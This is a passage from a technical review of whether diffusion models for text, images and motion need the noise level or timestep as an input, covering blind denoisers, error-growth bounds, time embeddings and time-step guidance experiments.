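Zheng and colleagues found that networks performed similarly with and without the time as an input, and that supplying the mask fraction instead made little difference. They also tested a network that does receive the time, storing its predictions and reusing them at later times whenever the text had not changed. This did not lower the quality of the output, which is fairly direct evidence that the time had little influence on that network's predictions, at least over the gaps between changes.

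These networks were far smaller than LLaDA. The main MDLM network has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The experiments also cannot distinguish a network that has no use for the timestep from one that counts the masks itself, because both would perform equally well without the timestep as an input.

In theory, the timestep is more useful for random replacement than for masking, so comparing models with and without it would be more informative there. The two models would have to differ only in whether they receive s. If a model generates good text without s, its success shows that the input isn't necessary, but not how much it would have helped.

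### Text models of 2025 and 2026

LLaDA, Dream and iLLaDA take only the masked text as input, but some masked models still take the timestep too. *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (2025) evaluates models for 128-token sequences with and without time conditioning.

DiffusionGemma is the most important case outside the masked family. It uses random tokens, whereas most recent text diffusion models use masks (*Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind trained Gemma 4, an ordinary language model with about 25 billion parameters, to restore corrupted blocks of 256 tokens. For each block, the training program drew a noise level between 0 and 1 and used it as the probability of replacing each token with a random one. Generation starts with 256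 random tokens and takes up to 48 steps, though about 12 are usually enough.

The network receives the current block, its stored representation of the earlier text, and a self-conditioning signal from its previous predictions, but no timestep. The sampler does use the time, to lower the temperature from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 steps, which sharpens the probabilities from which it draws words.

*One Block Ahead* (2026), which builds on DiffusionGemma, writes the time as an additional input to the network. This is probably a slip of notation, because Google DeepMind omits the time from both its equation and its sampling algorithm, and its parameter counts include a self-conditioning module but no timestep module. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, likewise describes only the block and the self-conditioning signal as passing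 from one step to the next.

That signal, an average of word embeddings weighted by the previous step's probabilities, may partly substitute for a timestep. If the previous prediction strongly favoured the word now visible, the sampler probably kept that word; if the prediction gave it almost no probability, the word is probably random. The signal can thus mark many of the corrupted tokens. It also carries some information about the time, because the sampler applies the temperature before computing the average.

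The large vocabulary also helps. DiffusionGemma has about 262,000 tokens, so the likelihood ratio for a visible word is about 29,000 even at s = 0.9. The context must therefore count very strongly against a word before the best prediction is to replace it.

DiffusionGemma correctly answers 73.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, so a random-replacement model can perform well without a timestep. Gemma 4 scores 82.3%, but the gap is weak evidence about the effect of omitting the timestep, because the two models also differ in how they generate text and in their training.

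Text models that work with continuous vectors still receive the timestep. *Towards Latent Diffusion Suitable For Text* (2026) uses a network to learn the corruption process and compares two ways of giving that network the timestep. When the network added the timestep embedding to its activations, the learned corruption stayed the same from t = 0.1 onwards. With adaptive layer normalisation, which scales and shifts activations by amounts computed from the timestep, the corruption changed with t. The second version predicted text much better but did worse on measures of diversity and memorisation. The way a model receives the timestep can therefore determine whether the model uses it.

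### Why a network might still count the masks

Rulli and colleagues found a signal of denoising progress in LLaDA and Dream, and *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) reports that small masked models also compute the mask fraction. These findings are surprising given the theory, but they are consistent with the proofs, which show only that s adds no information beyond the visible tokens. A network still has to turn those tokens into a prediction, and the mask fraction may be a useful intermediate result.

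Suppose the word "ferry" is visible twice in a 500-token text. If 450 tokens are visible, "ferry" makes up about 0.4% of the visible tokens. If only 50 are visible, it makes up 4%, and is about ten times as likely to be behind any given mask. The ideal predictor accounts for this difference because its input is the whole visible text. A network that has counted two occurrences of "ferry" also needs the number of visible tokens to convert that count into a probability.

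The same problem arises with confidence. Transformers combine information from other positions through attention, which computes weighted averages. An average over 50 visible words has about three times the random error of an average over 450, but a network can't tell from the average alone how many words went into it. It could use the mask fraction to calibrate its confidence, making flatter predictions when few words are visible. This would fit the finding that steering LLaDA towards a later stage makes it more confident.

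Another possible use is predicting where a response ends. Masked models write into a fixed-length window and fill the unused positions with end-of-text tokens. Suppose half the responses in a dataset fill 100 positions of a 256-position window and the other half fill all 256. When everything is masked, the best prediction for position 200 is a 50% chance of an end-of-text token. Once any position after the hundredth is visible, the length is certain. In training, even a text with 90% of its tokens masked almost always has such a position visible. The network could therefore use a high mask fraction as a signal to fall back on typical lengths.

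The mask fraction would be a poor indicator of response length when LLaDA generates in blocks from left to right. The sampler can then fill half the window while every later position is still masked, so the network would have to use the positions of the visible tokens. DiffusionGemma has no masks to count, but it also has to determine response length, and Engels and colleagues found that it predicts this length early in denoising.

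The signal could also be a by-product of attention. All masks enter the first layer as the same vector, so each contributes the same value to an attention head. If the head weights every position equally, its output includes that value multiplied by the mask fraction. A head that averages over the text for some other purpose would therefore add the mask fraction to the residual stream even if no later layer used it.

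## Image models trained without the noise level

For CIFAR-10-sized images, the ideal blind network and the ideal conditioned network give nearly the same output at any one step. But generation takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and small differences can add up. To test whether they do, researchers train the same network with and without the noise level as an input and compare the generated images.

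### Results on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. For each of several diffusion methods, they used the same program to train a conditioned model and a blind one, which received a zero in place of the timestep. The network for CIFAR-10 had 56 million parameters. They tuned settings such as the learning rate on the conditioned model and reused them for the blind one, which if anything favours the conditioned model.

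They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, a program passes 50,000 generated images and the real images through an image-recognition network, then measures how far apart the two sets of activations are in their averages and spreads. Lower scores are better, and strong models reach about 2 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Sampler and network evaluations | FID with timestep | FID without |
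|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | deterministic, 35 | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| Flow matching, Euler steps | deterministic, 100 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Flow matching, RK45 steps | deterministic, about 127 | 2.53 | 2.63 |
| iDDPM, predicts the noise | random, 500 | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| iDDPM, predicts the clean image | random, 500 | 5.64 | 6.33 |
| DDIM | deterministic, 100 | 3.99 | 40.90 |
| DDIM with added noise | random, 100 | 8.07 | 10.85 |
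| uEDM | deterministic, 35 | 2.04 | 2.23 |

A deterministic sampler always turns the same starting noise into the same picture, while a random one adds fresh noise after each step. EDM, a 2022 design, performs very well with few steps. iDDPM refines the method of Ho and colleagues, and DDIM is a faster way to sample from such models.

Most models produced somewhat worse but still good images when trained without the noise level. Deterministic DDIM was the exception, producing images with recognisable shapes that were noisy or over-saturated.

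Removing the timestep improved flow matching's score from 3.01 to 2.61 with Euler's method, which moves in a straight line during each step. With RK45, a more accurate method that chooses its own step sizes, the model given the timestep did better, scoring 2.53 against 2.63. Across the three solvers that Sun and colleagues tried, scores ranged from 2.61 to 2.63 without the timestep and from 2.53 to 3.01 with it. Removing the timestep may therefore have made the path easier to follow in coarse steps without improving the network's predictions.

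The pattern was similar on other data. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, flow matching improved from 5.15 to 4.85 without the timestep. On 64 × 64 photographs of faces, EDM worsened from 2.64 to 3.59. Consistency models, which generate a picture in one or two steps, also lost some quality but did not fail.

### How small errors grow

To explain why DDIM fails and the others don't, Sun and colleagues derived a bound on the difference between the blind and conditioned results. Each step of a sampler has the form

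next image = κ × (current image) + η × (network output) + fresh noise

The schedule fixes κ and η for every step. Suppose both samplers start from the same noise. At step i, the blind output differs from the conditioned one by at most δᵢ, so the step introduces an error of at most

Bᵢ = |ηᵢ| δᵢ

Later steps can magnify this error because the network then receives a slightly different image. If Lⱼ measures how strongly the conditioned output at step j responds to a change in its input, the error grows by a factor of at most κⱼ + |ηⱼ|Lⱼ at that step. Aᵢ is the product of these factors over all steps after step i, and the final images differ by at most the sum of AᵢBᵢ over all steps.

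The rate at which later steps magnify an error matters more than the error's initial size. Over 50 later steps, an error grows 2.7-fold if each step magnifies it by 2%, and 117-fold if each magnifies it by 10%.

The bound depends only on the schedule and the dataset, so Sun and colleagues could compute it without training a network. For 100 deterministic steps, excluding the last ten, the bound was about 10 for flow matching and uEDM, 140 for EDM and more than 100,000 for DDIM. The ranking matches the FID results, although comparing four methods is a small test.

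The bound is very loose as a prediction of the actual error. A CIFAR-10 image, treated as a vector of 3,072 numbers, has a norm of about 28, so even a bound of 10 allows a large change. The totals are much larger when the last ten steps are included, because the ideal output changes very sharply near clean data, though a trained network smooths out these changes. Sun and colleagues estimated δ and L from ten random samples per step, so the figures are not strict guarantees.

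They used the bound to design uEDM, a version of EDM for blind networks. EDM multiplies the network's output by a factor that depends on the noise level, about 0.05 at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 at σ = 5. A blind network therefore has to infer the noise level well enough to scale its output correctly before this multiplication. uEDM sets the factor to 1 at every level. This raises the conditioned model's FID only slightly, from 1.99 to 2.04, and lowers the blind model's FID from 3.36 to 2.23. The program around the network still uses the scheduled noise level to rescale the input and to set each step.

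### Why random noise rescues DDIM

A blind DDIM model works much better if its sampler adds random noise. Sun and colleagues varied the amount from none (λ = 0) to the full amount that iDDPM uses (λ = 1). With 500 steps and a cosine schedule, the blind model's FID fell steadily, from 34.56 at λ = 0 to 21.33 at 0.4, 7.53 at 0.8 and 5.51 at 1. The conditioned model's FID stayed between 2.52 and 3.13 throughout.

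They suggest that random noise lets errors cancel. A deterministic sampler may make a similar error at every step, and 100 equal errors in the same direction add up to 100 times one error. If their directions are random, the total is typically only ten times one error.

A calculation points to a second reason. Suppose the schedule calls for noise to fall from σ = 1.0 to σ = 0.5 in one step, but the image contains noise of 1.1, and the network can separate the picture from the noise perfectly. A blind noise predictor outputs the noise pattern at a standard strength of 1, because all its training targets had that strength. The deterministic sampler subtracts 0.5 times this pattern, which leaves noise of 0.6. The excess is still 0.1, but it is now 20% of the intended noise.

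By contrast, if only one clean picture is possible, the best output for a network conditioned on the noise level is the difference between the noisy and clean pictures, divided by the scheduled σ of 1.0. This output has a strength of 1.1. When the sampler halves σ to 0.5, it subtracts 0.55 and leaves 0.55, so the excess noise also halves, from 0.1 to 0.05.

The fully random sampler subtracts 0.75 times the predicted pattern and then adds fresh noise of strength 0.43. With a blind network, 0.35 of the old noise remains. The squares of independent noise strengths add, so the total strength is √(0.35² + 0.43²), or about 0.56. Fresh noise of the correct strength has replaced most of the old noise, and the excess has nearly halved again. This is consistent with the noisy or over-saturated pictures that blind DDIM produces, since a deterministic sampler cannot later correct for removing too little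 or too much noise.

### Noise prediction and velocity prediction

Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026), in *The Geometry of Noise*, trace the difference between methods to what the network predicts. They treat deterministic sampling as continuous motion, in which the image changes at a rate of

μ(t) × (image) + ν(t) × (network output)

Replacing the conditioned network with one that isn't given the noise level changes only the second term, so the error in the rate is the gain ν(t) times the difference between the two networks' outputs.

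Near clean data, a noise predictor must divide a small remainder by the small noise level b. A conditioned network can use the true b, but the best blind network uses the average of 1/b over its noise-level posterior. If b is 0.10 and the posterior is split evenly between 0.09 and 0.11, the average of 1/b is 10.1 instead of 10, so the output is 1% too large. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues call this relative error the Jensen gap. It disappears only if the posterior narrows to the true value.

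The gain then magnifies any remaining error. In the scheme of Ho and colleagues, the variance b² grows roughly in proportion to time near clean data. A noise predictor's gain there is the rate at which b changes, which is proportional to 1/b, so it is ten times as large at b = 0.01 as at b = 0.1. Flow matching predicts a velocity, ε − x, which the sampler uses directly as the rate of change, so its gain is always 1 and does not magnify the error.

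Networks that predict the clean image have an even larger gain, proportional to 1/b². But when the input is close to one of a finite set of pictures, the best prediction is that picture at any low noise level. The paper shows that the difference between the blind and conditioned outputs then shrinks faster than the gain grows as the noise falls. In tests by Sun and colleagues, removing the timestep worsened FID by only 0.69 points for the iDDPM variant that predicts the clean image, against 2.38 for the one that predicts noise.

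The analysis overstates the danger near clean data. The gain grows without limit as b approaches zero, but the sampler spends very little time there. The total gain over the last part of the run equals the remaining change in b, which is small. Noise prediction also does not always fail, since random samplers work with noise predictors that aren't given the noise level.

The schedule matters as well as the target. On flow matching's straight-line schedule, a noise predictor has a gain of 1/(1 − t), which is close to 1 near clean data. If only one clean picture is possible, the paper's formulas then give the noise and velocity predictors the same error near clean data. The noise predictor is at a disadvantage earlier in the run, with a gain of 10 at t = 0.9. DDIM and flow matching differ in both target and schedule, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

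Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues trained blind and conditioned versions of a noise predictor and a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10, house numbers and pictures of clothing. The blind noise predictor produced pictures full of noise, while the blind flow-matching model's pictures looked about as good as the conditioned version's. They judged the pictures by eye. They trained for only 10,000 steps of 128 images, about 1% of the images that Sun and colleagues used for iDDPM, so some of the blind noise predictor's failure may come from too little training.

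A second experiment varied how easy it is to infer the noise level. The data were points on concentric circles in a plane, embedded in spaces of 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. In two dimensions, both blind models produced a diffuse cloud. Blind flow matching produced clean circles from 8 dimensions up, while the blind noise predictor left scattered points at 8 and 32 and produced clean circles only at 128. The analysis predicts this because more dimensions narrow the posterior and leave less error to magnify.

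### When the schedule and the picture disagree

In tests by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, a standard sampler's images contained less noise than the schedule specified. This happened both with a schedule that lowers σ by a constant factor per step and with the one designed for EDM.

To test the effect of the mismatch, they gave a conditioned denoiser noisy pictures with a deliberately wrong σ. At each of three true noise levels, its error was lowest when the supplied σ was correct. A σ that was too low left noise in the picture, and one that was too high blurred it. A schedule whose σ is higher than the actual noise level should therefore remove some detail from the finished picture.

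Their blind sampler, which measures the noise while sampling, avoids the problem. In the experiments, it added fresh noise with a variance proportional to the measured σ̂². σ fell by the same proportion at every step, as expected under this rule.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared the two approaches on 80 × 80 photographs of faces and bedrooms, using networks of 13 million parameters. Both samplers started from the same noise and took about 1,000 steps. The blind sampler's pictures looked better, and for faces they also looked better with about 100 and 17,000 steps. They judged quality by eye and did not report FID scores.

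The two networks removed noise equally well in single-step tests, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the difference to the samplers. But the samplers differ in more than the mismatch, including how much fresh noise they add. A more direct test would be to give the conditioned network the measured noise level at each step. If the mismatch is the cause, that network's pictures should improve.

Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation*, expect the same problem when a sampler takes large steps. A large step can carry the image out of the range typical for its scheduled noise level, where a conditioned network has had little training. A blind network trains on all noise levels together and responds to the image as it is. In their experiments, blind models performed better with large steps under guidance, which pushes the output towards a desired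 property.

This result is compatible with the DDIM calculation, in which the scheduled level helped, because in both cases a conditioned network's output depends on the schedule as well as on the image. That dependence can pull a deterministic sampler back towards its schedule, but it also makes the prediction less accurate whenever the supplied level is wrong.

### Other networks and data

Chávez compared networks with and without the timestep for two designs. One was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it. The other was a small version of DiT, the patch-based transformer of Peebles and Xie.

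| Data and network | FID with timestep | FID without |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiT | 51.32 | 34.74 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | 52.67 | 41.18 |
| CelebA faces, DiT | 70.04 | 70.48 |
| CelebA faces, U-Net | 69.82 | 63.63 |

Three of the four networks scored better without the timestep, but Chávez calls the comparison inconclusive. Each model trained once, for only 100 epochs (passes through the data), on a single consumer graphics card. The conditioned CIFAR-10 models scored above 50, while Sun and colleagues reached about 3 with the same kind of noise prediction. A gap of ten or more points at this stage could reflect how quickly each network learns and could disappear with more training.

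In *Distance Marching for Generative Modeling*, Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2026) removed the timestep and changed the training loss to compensate. They argue that a flow-matching network without the timestep averages over too many possible clean images, which pulls its early steps towards the average of the dataset. Their loss divides each squared error by roughly the squared distance between the noisy image and its clean original, so nearby clean images count for more.

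On ImageNet, the resulting blind model's FID was 9.5% to 24.7% lower than that of flow matching with the timestep, depending on the network. A blind model can therefore do well on a large and varied dataset. But Wang and colleagues also changed the loss and the sampler, so the improvement doesn't show that removing the timestep helps.

The clearest case of harm comes from AGRoL, a model of human movement that Du, Kips and colleagues (2023) describe in *Avatars Grow Legs*. It reconstructs whole-body motion from the tracked positions of a headset and two hand controllers, generating 196 frames at a time in five denoising steps. The network consists mostly of fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

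| Version | Position error (cm) | Velocity error (cm/s) | Jitter (100 m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestep added at every block | 3.71 | 18.59 | 7.26 |
| Timestep joined to the input once | 3.79 | 21.99 | 13.30 |
| Timestep added to the input once | 4.01 | 23.60 | 15.02 |
| No timestep | 3.63 | 22.80 | 15.23 |
| Same network without diffusion | 3.93 | 22.85 | 13.01 |

Removing the timestep slightly reduced the position error but doubled the jitter, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. Real movement in the test data had a jitter of 4.00. Without the timestep, the model's motion was no smoother than that of an ordinary network of the same design that predicts the motion in a single pass.

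A lack of information in the input can't easily explain this. Each frame contains 132 numbers, so a sequence has 25,872, more than eight times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. If the clean motion were known, one could estimate the noise level from these numbers to within about 0.4%.

The problem seems to be that the network loses information about the noise level. Supplying the timestep only at the input helped little, and Du and colleagues suggest that the fully connected layers mix it with everything else until it is lost. A noise level that the network inferred itself could be lost in the same way. The network also normalises its activations in every block, which may erase their overall size, one of the simplest clues to the amount of noise.

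### Conditioning on a predicted timestep

Sun and colleagues also tested giving the denoiser an estimate of the timestep instead of the true value. In one version, they trained their small convolutional estimator of t, then froze it and trained a denoiser that received its estimate. In another, they trained the estimator and the denoiser together from scratch, without giving the estimator the true timestep. They compared both versions with the ordinary conditioned and blind models.

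For iDDPM, EDM and flow matching, the two versions with an estimator performed about as well as the blind model. Sun and colleagues conclude that all three versions may have the same source of error, the uncertainty about t that remains once the image is known.

The result rules out some other explanations for the gap between conditioned and blind models. The denoiser with the frozen estimator has the same timestep input and extra parameters as the conditioned model, so neither can explain the conditioned model's advantage. If blind networks had trouble working out the noise level, an accurate estimate should have helped them, but it didn't. The true timestep gives the network the noise level the sampler uses to compute its next step, which no estimate from the image can provide. In the DDIM calculation, this information allowed the conditioned network to reduce the excess noise.

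The experiment doesn't show that a blind network contains its own estimate of t, like the separate estimator's. The estimator computes its number from the noisy image, which the denoiser receives anyway, so the number adds no information. The best possible output is therefore the same in all three versions, and any network that comes close to it will score about the same, however it works inside. Even in the jointly trained version, the number the estimator passes to the denoiser need not be the timestep, because nothing in the training requires it to be.

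The same limit applies to every experiment that removes the noise-level input and scores the output. A good FID, like an accurate single denoising step, doesn't show whether a network without that input forms one estimate of the noise level for the whole picture. A failure is ambiguous too, because AGRoL's network may never have computed the noise level, or may have computed it and then lost it. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the activations, for example with probes like those researchers have trained on a transformer that receives no timestep.

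## How a supplied timestep acts inside image networks

When an image model receives the timestep as an input, researchers can trace how the model converts that number into a vector, called the time embedding, and how the vector affects each layer.

### From a number to a vector

Huang, Son and Xiong (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, give the usual formula, which turns step n into m pairs of numbers:

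sin(ω₁n), cos(ω₁n), …, sin(ωₘn), cos(ωₘn)

The frequencies ω start at 1 and fall by a constant factor from one pair to the next. How far they fall depends on a setting called the maximum period, typically 10,000. Real models use dozens of pairs, but four are enough for an example. With frequencies of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, steps 500 and 510 become:

| Frequency | Step 500 (sine, cosine) | Step 510 (sine, cosine) |
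|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.47, −0.88 | 0.87, 0.49 |
| 0.1 | −0.26, 0.96 | 0.67, 0.74 |
| 0.01 | −0.96, 0.28 | −0.93, 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 0.48, 0.88 | 0.49, 0.87 |

The high frequencies distinguish neighbouring steps, and the low ones show roughly where a step lies in the run. Huang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity of two such vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) depends only on the number of steps between them. In this example, it is 0.88 for steps one apart and 0.42 for steps ten apart.

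A small network then converts the sines and cosines into the time embedding. Training this network can enlarge some of these differences and shrink others. Models that generate a requested class of image, such as DiT, add a vector for the class to the time embedding, and their layers receive only the sum.

### A scale and a shift in every layer

A convolutional layer holds its activations in channels, each of which is a grid of values covering the image. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) computes a scale γ and a shift β for each channel from the time embedding, and applies them at every position in the grid:

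modulated activation = γ × activation + β

Each layer has its own learned weights for computing γ and β, so the same embedding can have a different effect in each one.

DiT uses a related method called adaLN-Zero, a form of adaptive layer normalisation. If u is the residual stream at one patch and LN(u) is its normalised version, then

layer input = (1 + γ) × LN(u) + β

new u = u + α × (layer output)

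The extra vector α is a gate that controls how much the layer adds to the stream. It is zero at the start of training, which gives the method its name. A DiT block applies this procedure twice, once for attention and once for its feed-forward network, so it computes six vectors from each embedding.

Suppose a normalised activation is 0.5. At step 900, with γ = −0.6 and β = 0, the layer receives 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. At step 100, with γ = 1 and β = 0.1, it receives 0.5 × (1 + 1) + 0.1 = 1.1. If the layer outputs 2, a gate of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the stream, while a gate of 0.8 adds 1.6. The timestep can therefore almost switch off a channel, or a whole layer, for part of the run.

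This flexibility takes many parameters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Pre-trained Autoregressive Diffusion Transformer*, cite an estimate that adaLN-Zero adds about 28% to a model's parameter count. In their video model, they replaced it with a rotation with no learned parameters. The squared weights on picture and noise sum to 1, so the weights are the cosine and sine of an angle, and each block rotates its activations by that angle.

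We would expect to find the timestep in the activations of such a network, because every layer adds the same time-dependent shift β to every patch. A probe could read the timestep from β alone, even if the input were an unrelated picture. It is more informative to ask how many dimensions the signal occupies, which layers depend on it, and what happens when the supplied timestep is wrong.

### How many dimensions the signal occupies

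Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that explains most of the remaining variance, and so on. *Alleviating Distortion in Image Generation via Multi-Resolution Diffusion Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the scales and shifts of DiT-XL/2, a trained DiT with 675 million parameters, and found that two components explained most of the variance.

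They concluded that a simpler function might be enough, and replaced the learned network with

γ(t) = s(t)p₁ + (1 − s(t))p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are learned vectors and s(t) moves smoothly between 0 and 1 as t changes. The shift has the same form, with two vectors of its own. This is even more restrictive than two components, because each vector can only move along a straight line between two endpoints.

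In their multi-resolution network, replacing adaLN-Zero with this function improved FID on 64 × 64 ImageNet from 7.91 to 5.21 and cut the parameter count from 218 million to 154 million. One dimension per scale or shift was therefore enough for that network, although each normalisation layer still learned its own endpoints and s(t). The comparison is weaker evidence about DiT, because adaLN-Zero worked poorly in the convolutional parts of the new network. In a plain transformer, adaLN-Zero had reached an FID of 5.44, compared with 5.85 when the timestep was supplied as an extra token.

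In *Three Creates All*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed the time embedding before the layers turn it into scales and shifts. Across 121 noise levels, the first two components explained about 97% of the variance (77.72% and 19.41%).

They attribute this to the embedding being computed from a single number. That can't be the whole explanation, because a curve traced by one number can bend through many dimensions. Over 1,000 steps, the variance of the eight sines and cosines in the example above is spread so evenly that two components would explain only about a third of it. The low dimensionality must also depend on the range of times the network receives and on what the small network learned. A low-dimensional curve also appears in text models that receive no timestep.

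In the same analysis of the FiLM parameters, pooled over layers and times, even 30 components explained only 90.49% of the variance. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the embedding is a bottleneck, too simple for the scales and shifts the layers need. But the layers compute those scales and shifts from the embedding by an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which cannot add dimensions. Within one layer, they should therefore vary over time in about as few directions as the embedding does, unless the map greatly magnifies the remaining 3% of the embedding's variance. Most of the extra dimensions probably reflect differences between layers, since each layer has its own map.

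### Different effective times for different layers

Every layer normally receives the same timestep. Cai and colleagues examined whether this is best when a sampler takes very few steps. In a four-step run, the first step lowers the noise level σ from 80 to 9.72, and a single network evaluation has to represent that whole range.

One study generated accurate reference images with 61 steps, then repeated individual large steps while varying only the noise level supplied to the network. The output came closest to the reference when the supplied level was between the levels at the start and end of the step, whereas samplers normally supply the starting level. The best level moved towards the starting level as the steps got smaller, so the difference between them comes from the size of the steps.

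When they repeated the search for individual layers, comparing each layer's activations with those from the reference run, the best value varied by layer. The activations also followed differently shaped paths during denoising. In the first layer, two components explained 99% of the variation along one path, but in middle layers, four or five were needed to explain 90%. These paths reflect changes in the image as well as the timestep, so their dimensionality doesn't measure the supplied signal.

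To use these differences, Cai and colleagues froze the network and learned a separate embedding for each layer at each step. They adjusted the embeddings until a short run followed the images of a longer, more accurate one. For comparison, they also learned one embedding per step and shared it among all layers. The FID scores on CIFAR-10 were:

| Sampler | Network evaluations | Ordinary embedding | Learned, shared by all layers | Learned, one per layer |
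|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 3 | 93.36 | 15.60 | 5.29 |
| DDIM | 6 | 36.08 | 5.18 | 2.87 |
| iPNDM | 3 | 47.98 | 18.75 | 6.63 |
| iPNDM | 6 | 7.05 | 5.30 | 3.26 |
| DPM-Solver++ | 3 | 110.00 | 24.77 | 5.54 |
| DPM-Solver++ | 6 | 11.99 | 5.34 | 3.60 |

Most of the gain at three evaluations came from replacing the ordinary timestep embedding with a learned one. Giving each layer its own embedding then reduced the remaining FID by about two thirds or more. For DDIM with three evaluations, the new embeddings were 0.125% of the model's size, and training them took about eight minutes on one consumer graphics card.

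The gains show how strongly this input can control a trained network. They are weaker evidence that each layer needs a different timestep, because the learned vectors need not correspond to any timestep. Thirty components explained only 84.53% of the variance in the learned vectors, whereas two explained 97% of the variance in the ordinary embeddings. Much of the improvement may come from adjustments that no real timestep could produce. A more direct test would select one of the ordinary embeddings separately for each layer.

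### Giving the network a false timestep

The simplest way to test whether a network relies on its timestep is to supply a wrong one, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues did for single denoising steps.

Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024), in *No Training, No Problem*, used false timesteps to improve images, in a method called time-step guidance. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the correct timestep t and once with a disturbed version t̃. If D is the network's estimate of the clean image, the sampler uses

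D(z, t̃) + w × [D(z, t) − D(z, t̃)]

With w = 1 this is just the ordinary output. Larger values push the result away from the output for the false timestep.

Sadat and colleagues first illustrated the idea with false timesteps that were always too low, which produced soft pictures, or always too high, which produced noisy ones. Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw the opposite in single denoising steps, but the guidance formula explains the difference. Suppose a pixel's clean value is 0.80. The network returns 0.80 with the correct timestep, and 0.84 with one that is too low, because it leaves some noise behind. With w = 2.5, the guided value is 0.84 + 2.5 × (0.80 − 0.84) = 0.74, which is below the clean value because the sampler has removed more than the noise.

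The full method avoids a consistent error in either direction by adding random Gaussian noise to the time embedding. It improved FID in all four of their main comparisons:

| Model | Type of generation | FID without guidance | FID with time-step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | No prompt | 69.38 | 56.65 |
| Stable Diffusion | Text prompt | 36.63 | 22.17 |
| DiT-XL/2 | No class | 48.67 | 29.03 |
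| DiT-XL/2 | Requested class | 15.49 | 6.39 |

The extra computation doesn't account for the gain, since doubling DiT-XL/2's ordinary steps from 100 to 200 lowered its FID only from 15.49 to 12.94. But guidance also reduced variety. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real images a model covers, fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, rose from 0.64 to 0.82.

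For a small error Δt in the timestep, the guided output is approximately

D(z, t) + (1 − w) × Δt × ∂D/∂t

The derivative ∂D/∂t measures how much the output changes when only the supplied timestep changes. If the output didn't depend on the timestep, the derivative would be zero and guidance would have no effect. The large changes in FID therefore show that these networks rely on their time embeddings. This reliance doesn't mean that the networks needed a timestep input, since many image models still work well when trained without one.

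Adding random noise to the timestep embedding also tests more than the effect of a false timestep. Ordinary embeddings lie close to a two-dimensional surface in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so the noise almost always moves an embedding to a point that matches no timestep. In DiT, the noise may also disturb the class information, which shares the same vector. Stable Diffusion receives its text prompt separately, so a disturbed prompt can't explain the improvement there.

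Sadat and colleagues also added noise to the embedding in only some of DiT-XL/2's layers. Adding it to roughly the first 5, 10 or 15 layers gave FID scores of 7.84, 6.85 and 7.65, all far below the 15.49 without guidance. A wrong embedding in the early layers is enough to change the output substantially. The test can't show how much the later layers depend on their own copies of the embedding, because every version disturbed the early layers.

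### Unusually large activations

In large diffusion transformers, a few positions in the residual stream hold values far larger than the rest. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports them in the vector for every image patch, at position 676 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, position 810 in Stable Diffusion 3, and positions 154 and 1,446 in Flux, another image model.

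In *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), Gan, Zhao and colleagues traced these values to the gate α in adaLN. The gate peaks at the same positions, so each layer adds an unusually large amount there. In Stable Diffusion 3, the values stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise level fell. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern.

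The image becomes cleaner as the timestep changes, so either the cleaner image or the supplied timestep could cause this growth. The link to the gate suggests that the timestep is the cause, because the network computes α from the timestep and the prompt without using the noisy image. Supplying a false timestep while holding the image fixed would separate the two causes more directly.

Gan and colleagues then set the large values to zero in a single block. The pictures kept their subjects and layout but lost fine detail, such as hair texture. The altered picture scored higher than the original in only 2.8% of comparisons on an automatic measure of human preference. It scored higher in 46% and 51% on two measures of how well a picture matched its prompt, so the content had hardly changed. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen positions had almost no visible effect.

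They conclude that the timestep controls the addition of detail, which mostly happens late in denoising, through these activations. The random control zeroed the same number of positions but did not match the size of the change. Zeroing a value of 150 changes the vector much more than zeroing an ordinary value, and it also affects all the other values through normalisation. Suppose the other 1,535 values in a Stable Diffusion 3 vector have a standard deviation of 1. The single value of 150 raises the standard deviation of the whole vector to about 4, so normalisation shrinks the others to about a quarter of their size. When the 150 is zeroed, the next layer receives the others about four times as large as before. This rescaling could cause the loss of detail even if the large activation does not specifically control detail.

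### When noise hides the content

A supplied timestep is exact at every noise level, while activations that depend on the image become less reliable as noise covers its content. *TSGate* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for an extra time signal in the attention layers of text-to-image models.

Their starting point is gated attention, which multiplies each attention output by a number between 0 and 1. The network computes this gate from the activations at the same position. Early in denoising, image positions contain mostly noise, so noise also drives the gate. TSGate adds a bias that depends only on the timestep:

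gate = sigmoid(content score + time bias)

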